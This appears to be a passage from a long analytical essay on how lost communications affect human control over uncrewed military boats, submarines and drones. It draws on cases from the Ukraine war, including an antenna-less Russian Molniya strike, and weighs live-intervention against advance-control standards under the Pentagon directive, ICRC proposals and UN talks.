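In August 2025, a worldwide outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats drifting off California during a test. Their operators could not reach them for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation based on internal Navy documents.

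Stopping was a reasonable response for a boat on a test range. But a stopped boat drifts, and in a current of half a metre a second it moves 1.8 kilometres in an hour. That matters little on open water but a great deal near rocks or a hostile coast.

The outage also shows how a shared link changes the risk for a group. If 24 boats each had an independent link that was down one percent of the time, they would almost never all lose contact at once. If they share one network with the same failure rate, they all lose contact one percent of the time. When the network returns, every boat reconnects at once, and if each needs 30 seconds of the operator's attention, the last one waits almost 12 minutes.

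Overload can interrupt control even when a network is working. In Navy tests in April 2025, Starlink struggled to carry the data needed to control several boats and flying drones at once. In its report, the Navy also faulted radios and network equipment from two other suppliers. A provider can also cut off service deliberately. According to Marine Link, Reuters had reported that Elon Musk, who runs Starlink's operator, SpaceX, unexpectedly cut off access for Ukrainian troops as they tried to retake territory.

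Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an expert on autonomous warfare, thinks a cheap service available almost everywhere is worth the risk of an outage. This is plausible for boats that can wait, but less so for a mission that needs a human decision within the hour, unless the boats carry a second link that doesn't depend on the same company.

### Long silences under water

Seawater absorbs radio waves within a short distance, so submerged vehicles mostly communicate by sound. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second, so a message takes about ten seconds to reach a vehicle 15 kilometres away, and the reply takes just as long. The links also carry little data. At 1,000 bits a second, a photograph of ten million bits would take almost three hours to send, so an operator who wants pictures usually has to wait until the vehicle surfaces and can use a satellite.

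A gap of several hours is therefore part of the plan, and the operator can infer nothing from silence until the vehicle misses a scheduled contact. Suppose the vehicle travels at two metres a second and surfaces every six hours. An unmeasured sideways current of a quarter of a metre a second would push it 5.4 kilometres from the expected place by the time it surfaces. If it never surfaces, the operator knows only that something went wrong during those six hours, somewhere along a 43-kilometre route.

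Pre-set responses matter more for underwater vehicles than for any other platform. The usual response is to float to the surface and call for help, which does not work under ice. In 2005, the British research vehicle Autosub2 disappeared beneath the Fimbul ice shelf in Antarctica. Investigators could not establish the cause, but thought the vehicle had probably either lost power or aborted its mission. In open water, aborting would have brought it to the surface, where a ship could have found it.

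### Keeping the operator connected by cable

In Ukraine, jamming has made dropouts routine for radio-controlled drones. In *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, Gosselin-Malo (2025) interviews a trainer from a Ukrainian National Guard drone unit, who describes a pilot losing control ten minutes into a flight. The unit then tries to work out why, using the drone's height, its route and radio-frequency data. During the flight, the pilot often can't tell whether jamming or a hill has cut the signal.

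Fibre-optic cable avoids the problem by keeping the pilot connected without radio. The rise to 70 percent that Vivdych reported in September 2026 covers only the National Guard. In April, StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) put the share at 32 percent for Ukraine as a whole and 24 percent for Russia, but gave no source.

Russia seems to have moved more slowly. In October 2025, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, cited a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv as saying that it still faced mostly radio-controlled drones because the Russians lacked trained operators. The institute also reported that a cable would reduce the range and warhead of the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing attack drone. Even so, Russia had stepped up its use of cable-guided Molniyas by November 19, 2026, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming*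 (2026). Safronov (2026) reports in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* that a Chinese company now sells reels of cable up to 100 kilometres long on the Russian market.

Controlling a drone by cable preserves more human control than any other response to jamming, because the pilot sees the target until impact and can turn the drone away at the last moment. The drawback is that each drone needs a trained pilot for the whole flight.

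### Letting the drone finish alone

With onboard guidance, software flies the last stretch. The pilot marks a target in the camera image, and the drone follows it and steers into it even if the signal is lost. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of this guidance to 2025 on small Ukrainian quadcopters and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. Russia had added it to Molniya drones by October 2025, according to *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss* (Kohanets).

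The best-known figures on the effect of autonomous navigation come from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, published in March 2025. According to the report, autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. At the midpoints of these ranges, a hit would take between one and two drones on average, instead of six or seven.

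The improvement is probably real, but lost links can't explain all of it. If Jajcay's team had lost no drones to jamming, its success rate could have risen by at most 31 percentage points, about half the increase in the CSIS figures. The rest may come from crews needing less skill, or from easier targets. The report also notes that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius". A test that used the same crews and targets, and switched the guidance on for half the flights, would better isolate the effect of the guidance. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of reporting by David Hambling, says developers claimed 80 percent while frontline commanders reported mixed results.

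In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), one pilot says his unit could not have hit an apparent Russian tank 20 kilometres away without AI guidance.

If the pilot chooses the target, the drone is without human control only just before impact. CSIS reports that the distance at which the software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two in good conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds, one kilometre in 36 and two in 72. As recognition improves, pilots can hand over to the software earlier, which leaves more time for a person to walk into the camera's view after the link has failed.

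It is less certain that the pilot always chooses the target. In 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, says that the Hornet, a fixed-wing drone, can lose its Starlink link in a steep dive, and that its software then completes the attack on a target the operator has selected. But George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says that the Hornet can select its target independently, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. Zhluktenko may be describing how crews use the drone, and Barros what it can do. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) gives a similar account of another drone, the Bumblebee, which can work with or without a pilot.

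For some targets, it is easy to defend letting a drone continue its attack after it loses contact with its operator. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in trucks. Drones that lost their signal followed programmed routes and struck their preset targets. A parked bomber is likely to be in the same place a few minutes later, and few civilians are present at a military airfield.

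### The Molniya without an antenna

On July 3, 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's government, said that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of the Molniya drone in large numbers around the city of Zaporizhzhia (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). The drone had a camera and a computer but no control antenna.

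Three days later, drones struck a petrol station in the city and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the strike. Ukrainian experts who examined the wreckage found a small Nvidia computer holding images of the terrain and code for recognising certain kinds of target. They believe an operator had programmed the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where it then picked out something to hit, for instance a propane tank. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

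There is strong evidence that nobody could have called the drone off, since it had no antenna and sent no signals. The evidence that software chose the exact point of impact is weaker, because it rests on the code and on how the experts believe the drone works. The findings also come from one side in the war. The newspaper's reporters photographed computers from two similar drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

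Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that ten Ukrainian drones cut their own links near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. Ukraine has not confirmed the claim. If the deaths did occur, they may not have been the first of their kind. The article adds that such drones may leave no operator logs or video. Without these records, commanders and investigators would be unable to find out why a drone attacked what it did.

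CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* says that captured V2U drones, like the Molniya, lack the parts an operator would need to control them. Beskrestnov says in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) that an operator can give such a drone a direction and a description, such as the first warehouse it comes to, instead of a particular target. The operator then does not know which building the drone will hit, even at launch.

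### Contact against recall

The solutions in use in Ukraine leave the operator with very different powers.

| Arrangement | Effect of jamming | When the operator can call off the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Radio control | Usually ends the flight | Until the signal breaks |
| Fibre-optic cable | None | Until impact, unless the cable breaks |
| Radio with guidance for the last stretch | Ends contact, but not the attack | Until the signal breaks |
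| No antenna | None | Only before launch |

Without a cable, a drone's resistance to jamming conflicts with its commander's ability to recall it. If a drone depends on constant radio contact, an enemy can stop it by interfering with the signal. If it needs no contact, jamming has no effect, but its own side can't recall it either. Ukraine first shot down an antenna-less Molniya in early July, using interceptor drones because there was no operator link to cut, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). If the Molniya's operator had wanted to save the people at the petrol station, they too would have had to shoot it down.

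One compromise is a drone that breaks off its mission unless its operator keeps renewing permission. Suppose the operator sends a renewal every ten seconds during a half-hour flight, and each has an 80 percent chance of arriving. If the drone breaks off after missing three in a row, it has about a two in three chance of breaking off needlessly. If it waits for six, the chance falls to about one percent. But if the operator withdraws permission by going silent, the drone continues for up to a minute, covering up to 1.8 kilometres at 30 metres a second.

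Requiring an operator to keep renewing a platform's permission to operate works well for patrol boats, reconnaissance aircraft and weapons that circle while they wait, because they lose little by stopping. Armies have less reason to accept this requirement for attacks at the front, where an enemy who jams the link for a minute would defeat every drone that depends on the link. The renewals must also be hard to forge, or an enemy could keep a drone flying after its operator had tried to stop it.

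For attacks under jamming, a better compromise is to require contact until a person has chosen a particular target, and only then let the drone finish the attack alone. The drone should break off if it loses sight of that target, since otherwise it may select another. The Pentagon's 2023 directive set a similar rule for some weapons that lose communications. Allowing the handover only in the last 300 metres would keep the time without human control short, although in heavy jamming the link may fail before the drone gets that close.

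A drone that has no contact with its operator after launch can still carry an expiry time, because a clock needs no link and jamming does not affect it. If the operator checked the target five minutes before launch and the drone may attack only within ten minutes of launch, it cannot act on information more than 15 minutes old. This limits how much the situation can have changed, but customers can arrive at an empty petrol station in much less than 15 minutes.

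## When control from a distance counts as human control

Whoever sets an expiry time is making a decision about the attack before launch. People disagree about whether such decisions can amount to human control. Some hold that somebody must be able to intervene while the weapon acts. Others hold that a person can exercise all the control that matters beforehand, by choosing the weapon, target, place and time.

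Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed "meaningful human control" in 2013 as a standard for every attack. States with very different aims could endorse the phrase because it left open how much control is meaningful and when a person must exercise it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons later asked delegates whether people can exercise control indirectly, for instance before a system selects and engages a target.

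### Stepping in during an attack

The case for live intervention has four premises:

1. An attack that was right at launch can be wrong by the time it lands.
2. Some of the changes that make it wrong are ones nobody foresaw.
3. Only a person in contact with the weapon can recognise such a change and respond to it.
4. That person will notice in time and make the right choice.

The laws of war support the premise that an attack can become wrong after the weapon is launched. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which most states have joined but the United States and Turkey have not, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A crew that receives no feedback can't break this rule after launch, because nothing more becomes apparent to them. But the same article also requires planners to take all feasible precautions when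 they choose their weapons, so a commander who had a missile with a data link available may have to explain why they fired one without a link.

When a weapon flies a long way to a town, an unforeseen change during the flight is a serious risk. Nobody asks for a way to recall a shell that lands in an empty valley after 30 seconds, because the flight is short and there is no one in the valley to harm.

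It is less clear whether only a person can recognise the change. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers borrow and then return before the strike. The bus looks the same on camera before and after, so neither software nor an operator watching the video could tell that the soldiers had returned it. The operator might still find out by radio from a scout, or from a colleague who has been following the bus since morning. In a case like this, the link is valuable mainly because it lets information from elsewhere affect the attack.

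The weakest premise is that the person will notice in time. When they had nothing else to do, supervisors of simulated aircraft overlooked problems for minutes at a time, and air defence crews with seconds to decide have shot down airliners. Suppose that when a visitor arrives in the earlier doorway example, the operator notices and stops the attack 60 percent of the time. This cuts the chance of hitting someone from 18 percent to about 7 on a five-minute flight, and from 2.4 percent to about 1 on a 30-second flight. The operator prevents the same share of mistakes on both flights, but there are many more to prevent on the longer one.

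An abort button does not guarantee a considered decision either. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that a legitimate decision to kill requires a person who has enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and who is accountable for the result. An operator with two seconds to press the button has almost no time to deliberate, even if the communications link is good.

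So the power to intervene is neither sufficient for control nor always necessary. The argument still supports a narrower demand, to keep that power wherever the situation may well change during the attack and a person would have a fair chance of noticing. Armies already do this more often than one would gather from the debate. According to the ICRC's (2026) position paper on autonomous weapons and the laws of war, almost all such weapons now in use have a human supervisor who can intervene in real time. Mines are the main exception, and the harm they did led states to negotiate treaties specifically on them.

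### Deciding before the operation

Devitt, the philosopher who compared weapons with an archer's arrow, makes the most developed case for control in advance in a chapter on what she calls "advance control directives". The model is the advance care directive, in which a patient records what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Devitt asks whether commanders could likewise authorise a machine's future actions while they still have time to think. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

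1. A person is responsible for an action only if they decided freely, knew enough and could reasonably foresee the result.
2. In very fast or very slow operations, nobody can meet these conditions as events happen.
3. People can meet them beforehand, with time and expert advice.
4. The machine will then behave as they foresaw.

Hardly anyone disputes the conditions for responsibility. The claim about fast operations is persuasive, since training can speed up a reflex but not careful reasoning. The claim about slow ones is weaker, because although a person can't concentrate for weeks on a vehicle crossing deep ocean at a few knots, they may not need to. One of Devitt's own examples is the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel made by the Australian company Ocius. It handles uneventful stretches itself, and remote operators take over when it has to avoid a collision or needs other human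 oversight. As long as operators have a link when they need one, a slow mission leaves plenty of time for live decisions.

Devitt proposes preparing for operations with simulations that slow events down or speed them up. Suppose software makes 20 choices in a ten-second engagement. If planners spend five minutes on each choice, the rehearsal takes 100 minutes, 600 times as long as the real event. A 30-day patrol with 20 choices fits into the same 100 minutes if the simulation runs 432 times faster than real time. In both cases, people examine the machine's behaviour at a pace they can follow, and can change its instructions before anyone is in danger.

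Rehearsal gives limited assurance that the machine will behave the same way in the field. If planners run 1,000 independent simulated missions and see no wrong attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, an army that flies 2,000 missions would make about six wrong attacks on average. Even this estimate assumes that the simulation resembles the battlefield, which an enemy will try to prevent. Devitt calls it an open question whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to meet ethical and legal concerns.

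The medical model has a mixed record too. The 2004 article *Enough*, by Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider, argued that living wills, a common form of advance directive, had largely failed, partly because people predict poorly what they would want in an illness they have never had. Commanders have much the same difficulty foreseeing a battle. Patients can also appoint a relative to interpret their wishes when something unexpected happens, but nobody can interpret a commander's wishes for a weapon that is out of contact. And a patient's directive concerns the patient's own body, while a commander's puts at risk other people who never agreed to it. This last difference matters less, because Devitt uses the comparison to show how someone can be responsible for a later act, and does not rely on the consent of those it affects.

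Supporters of live control would say that no directive can cover situations nobody foresaw. Including a default in the directive partly addresses this, such as an order to break off whenever the scene doesn't match anything in the rehearsals. But the default works only if the software can detect that a scene is unfamiliar, and a program that mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle may assign high confidence to that classification.

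One clear advantage of control in advance is that a written directive records who authorised what, on what evidence and within which limits, so investigators can compare it with what happened. An operator's snap decision may leave no comparable record. However, Devitt offers a method for drafting such directives but leaves open which limits they should contain, and a directive that allowed almost anything would also leave a clear record.

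### Does mission command carry over to machines?

Hepworth and colleagues also want to move from control to command, but they argue for it differently. They say that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and a "micro-management approach", and so holds armies back as robots become more capable. Their alternative, "meaningful human command", fits how many Western armies already direct people. Under mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army, a leader states the purpose, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to get there. A captain is still considered in control of a company without steering each soldier.

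There is also a good practical argument against requiring constant supervision. In battle, leaders die and units lose contact, so the requirement is hardest to meet when an army most needs guidance, but an order that explains its purpose can still guide units after the radio fails.

Mission command rests on trust, and only part of that trust has an equivalent in machines. Under Australian doctrine, trust depends on competence in the assigned task. Engineers can measure a machine's competence by running the same task a thousand times, and sometimes they can judge it better than a captain can judge a new lieutenant's. However, the results may be a poor guide to how the machine would perform a different task, while a sensible lieutenant usually knows when a task is beyond their ability.

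Trust between commanders and subordinates is also mutual, and the comparison with software is weakest here. Subordinates can tell a commander that an order makes no sense, and must refuse one that is plainly criminal. The 22 Predator and Reaper crew members who stopped or delayed strikes because something "did not feel right" show why this matters. A court can also try a subordinate for what they did, but if software attacks the wrong building, the only people to question are those who built, approved or sent it.

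Under mission command, soldiers have a duty to show disciplined initiative, which means departing from the plan when events have overtaken it and the commander's purpose requires something else. If an uncrewed aircraft leaves its assigned area because its software has inferred that it would serve that purpose better elsewhere, its commander can't tell initiative from a fault until later, if at all. Most commanders would rather it stayed in the area, but keeping it there gives up much of the benefit of mission command.

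Hepworth and colleagues rate several principles of mission command as "Yes and No" for machines, depending on the machine's role and the setting. The written parts of an order, such as the outcome and the limits, carry over fairly well, but the checks that human subordinates provide do not. Their criticism of meaningful human control is strongest against a demand for constant steering, which few of its supporters make. "Meaningful human command" is useful for describing who must answer for an attack, but less so for judging whether anyone could have prevented it.

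### Control over a longer period

The choice between live and advance control looks less stark when we consider a team over weeks instead of one operator at one moment. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), Jurriaan van Diggelen and colleagues treat control as something that extends over time and includes both earlier and real-time decisions by several people. Planners might approve a class of target and an area on Monday, an operator might launch a drone on Tuesday morning, and a commander might close half the area at noon. If the drone attacks at two o'clock, the decision that best explains the attack may be a day old. On this account, the attack can still count as a human decision, provided that the people who authorised it understood what they were authorising and someone would have changed the decision if the reasons for it had disappeared.

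This describes military practice well, but it brings a new risk. The planners may assume that the operator will check the target, while the operator assumes that the planners already have, so that all of them take part in the attack but none of them decides whether it should happen. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control that help to address this risk. A system must respond to the reasons that ought to matter, such as the presence of civilians, and it must be possible to trace what it does to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. Neither condition requires a live link, but the second would rule out a team in which each member relies on a check that another member never made.

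In 2019, Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher of Britain's defence laboratory listed what a person needs to stay in control of a system that uses AI. The person must be free to choose, be able to affect what the system does and have time to do so. They must also understand the situation well enough and be able to predict how the system will behave. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a legal study by the German parliament's research service, has similar criteria: understanding of the system, predictability, monitoring, effective means of intervention and a person to hold responsible. It treats weapons without a continuous data link as a special case.

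Such lists are most useful when each item has a time attached. A crew launching a homing missile can have everything on Boardman and Butcher's list until launch, but afterwards they may keep only the ability to predict what the missile will do. The operator of the drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia probably lacked understanding even at launch, because the operator had apparently left the choice of target to the software.

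### How the rules treat separation

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not mention live contact. In the UN talks in 2018, American diplomats said they preferred "judgment" to "control" because an operator could control every part of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, if all they did was press a button whenever the system recommended a strike. Experience with air defence supports this. But judgment without control is also limited, since a commander can judge a situation carefully at dawn and have no way to act on a better judgment at noon.

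Two of the directive's provisions deal directly with separation. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or request further instructions from the operator. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform loses communications, it may attack only targets that an authorised person has already selected. This second rule does not cover fully autonomous weapons, which the directive defines as able to select and engage targets with no further intervention once someone has activated them. The main safeguard for those is a review by senior officials before development and again before fielding, with exceptions mostly for supervised defensive systems. The update that President Trump ordered in June 2026 was due in early September, so the 2023 wording may not be final.

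The Red Cross asks for human control both before and during the use of autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that applies force when its sensors detect something matching a general target profile, so the user doesn't choose the particular target and probably won't know exactly when or where the strike will happen. Mines and some loitering munitions fit this definition, but a missile that locks on to a target a person has already picked does not. Since 2021, the Red Cross has called for limits on autonomous weapons' types of target and the duration, area and scale of their use, together with human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. It also regards a weapon as equivalent to "blind firing" if its user cannot understand, predict or explain its output.

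The August 2026 working paper adds a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This is a good way to deal with separation in time because the status of such objects changes slowly. A tank will almost certainly still be a military target in an hour, while a bus that soldiers borrowed may not be. The rule also works without a communications link. It does not protect a family walking past the tank, so limits on time and place still matter.

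States at the UN have come closer on wording than on substance. Their talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any of the 128 member states can block a decision. A group of government experts worked from a draft that changed over more than two years. Under that draft, the *Rolling Text* (2025), states were to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft clearly accepted some control in advance, since one way to do this was to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon could carry out by itself, so that those responsible could anticipate and control its effects.

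By the time the experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, the phrase had become "control and human judgment", and states immediately interpreted it differently. Turkey said that these words don't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, and that the text permits autonomous functions within limits a person authorised earlier, according to a United Nations transcript generated by speech recognition. The following week, Russia said that human control is important but that each state should choose its forms, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparatory meeting. In another United Nations session, a delegation defended the word "control", saying investigators need it to establish who is legally responsible when a weapon breaks the law.

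Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the same negotiations removed the draft's references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and that Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened the text. In the chair's account, the report still requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. Even so, the cuts do the most damage to the case for control in advance. An operator with a live link can sometimes correct a weapon that behaves unexpectedly, but someone who gave all their instructions beforehand relies entirely on the weapon being predictable. States that want freedom to use weapons without supervision therefore have the most reason to accept strict rules on predictability.

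The convention's Review Conference in November did not settle the matter. By then, a campaign coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the conference instead told the experts to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, without deciding whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference's president said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). States can therefore endorse human control for at least two more years without saying when a person must exercise it.

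### The four arrangements under each standard

The table shows how these standards apply to the steered drone, the satellite-linked aircraft, the supervised ground vehicle (assumed to be armed) and the fire-and-forget weapon. It splits the last two according to whether a person or the weapon picks the target.

| Arrangement | Somebody must be able to step in | Control beforehand is enough | Red Cross proposals | US directive (2023) |
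|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person-view drone | Passes until the link breaks | Passes | Outside them, since the pilot picks the target | Passes |
| Satellite-linked aircraft | Passes until the last useful moment to call off the attack | Passes | Outside them | Passes |
| Ground vehicle, person approves each shot | Passes if the person has time to judge | Passes | Outside them | Passes, with no new targets if the link fails |
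| Ground vehicle that picks targets | Passes only if the supervisor notices mistakes in time | Depends on tests and limits | Only military objects by nature, with limits and supervision | Senior review |
| Homing missile | Fails | Passes if little can change in flight | Outside them, since it follows a chosen target | Passes as semi-autonomous |
| Searching weapon | Fails | Depends on tests and limits | As for the vehicle that picks targets | Senior review |

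All the standards allow arrangements in which a person picks the target and watches it. Even then, a requirement for live intervention must allow for brief losses of contact, because a first-person-view drone often loses its link in the last seconds of a dive. Supporters of the requirement who allow this gap accept that short gaps can be harmless, so they have to say how long a gap may be.

A strict rule requiring live intervention would prohibit homing missiles that armies have used for decades, including ones that arrive within a minute of launch at a target somebody has just identified. The experts' chair instead drew the line at who selects the targets. In his reading of the report's description of autonomous weapons, a "specific group of targets" means a group that people have themselves determined, such as a particular formation, and not a class of objects from which the weapon makes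 its own selection. A HARM fired at a known radar meets this test, but a Harpy sent to look for any radar does not. The test is easier to apply than a time limit, but it doesn't account for how long the weapon will be away, so a cruise missile sent to one chosen building two hours' flight away also meets it.

The standards disagree most about weapons that search for their targets. One operator might let such a weapon hunt for radars for 20 minutes within five kilometres of a point at sea, and another for nine hours within 50 kilometres of a town. The second permission covers a hundred times the area for 27 times as long. Someone who accepts control exercised in advance could reasonably say that only the first operator has control. Under a standard that requires live intervention, neither does, and the American directive leaves the commander and the reviewers to judge the difference. The UN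 draft listed duration and area as things to limit but set no figures, which would have to differ between open sea and a city.

The Molniya that hit the petrol station does badly under all of these standards. Nobody could have stopped it after launch, and apparently nobody had chosen that petrol station beforehand. A petrol station is a military target only if an army is using it. Anyone defending the attack as humanly controlled would have to show that somebody knew enough at launch to judge whether every petrol station the drone might find was a military target.
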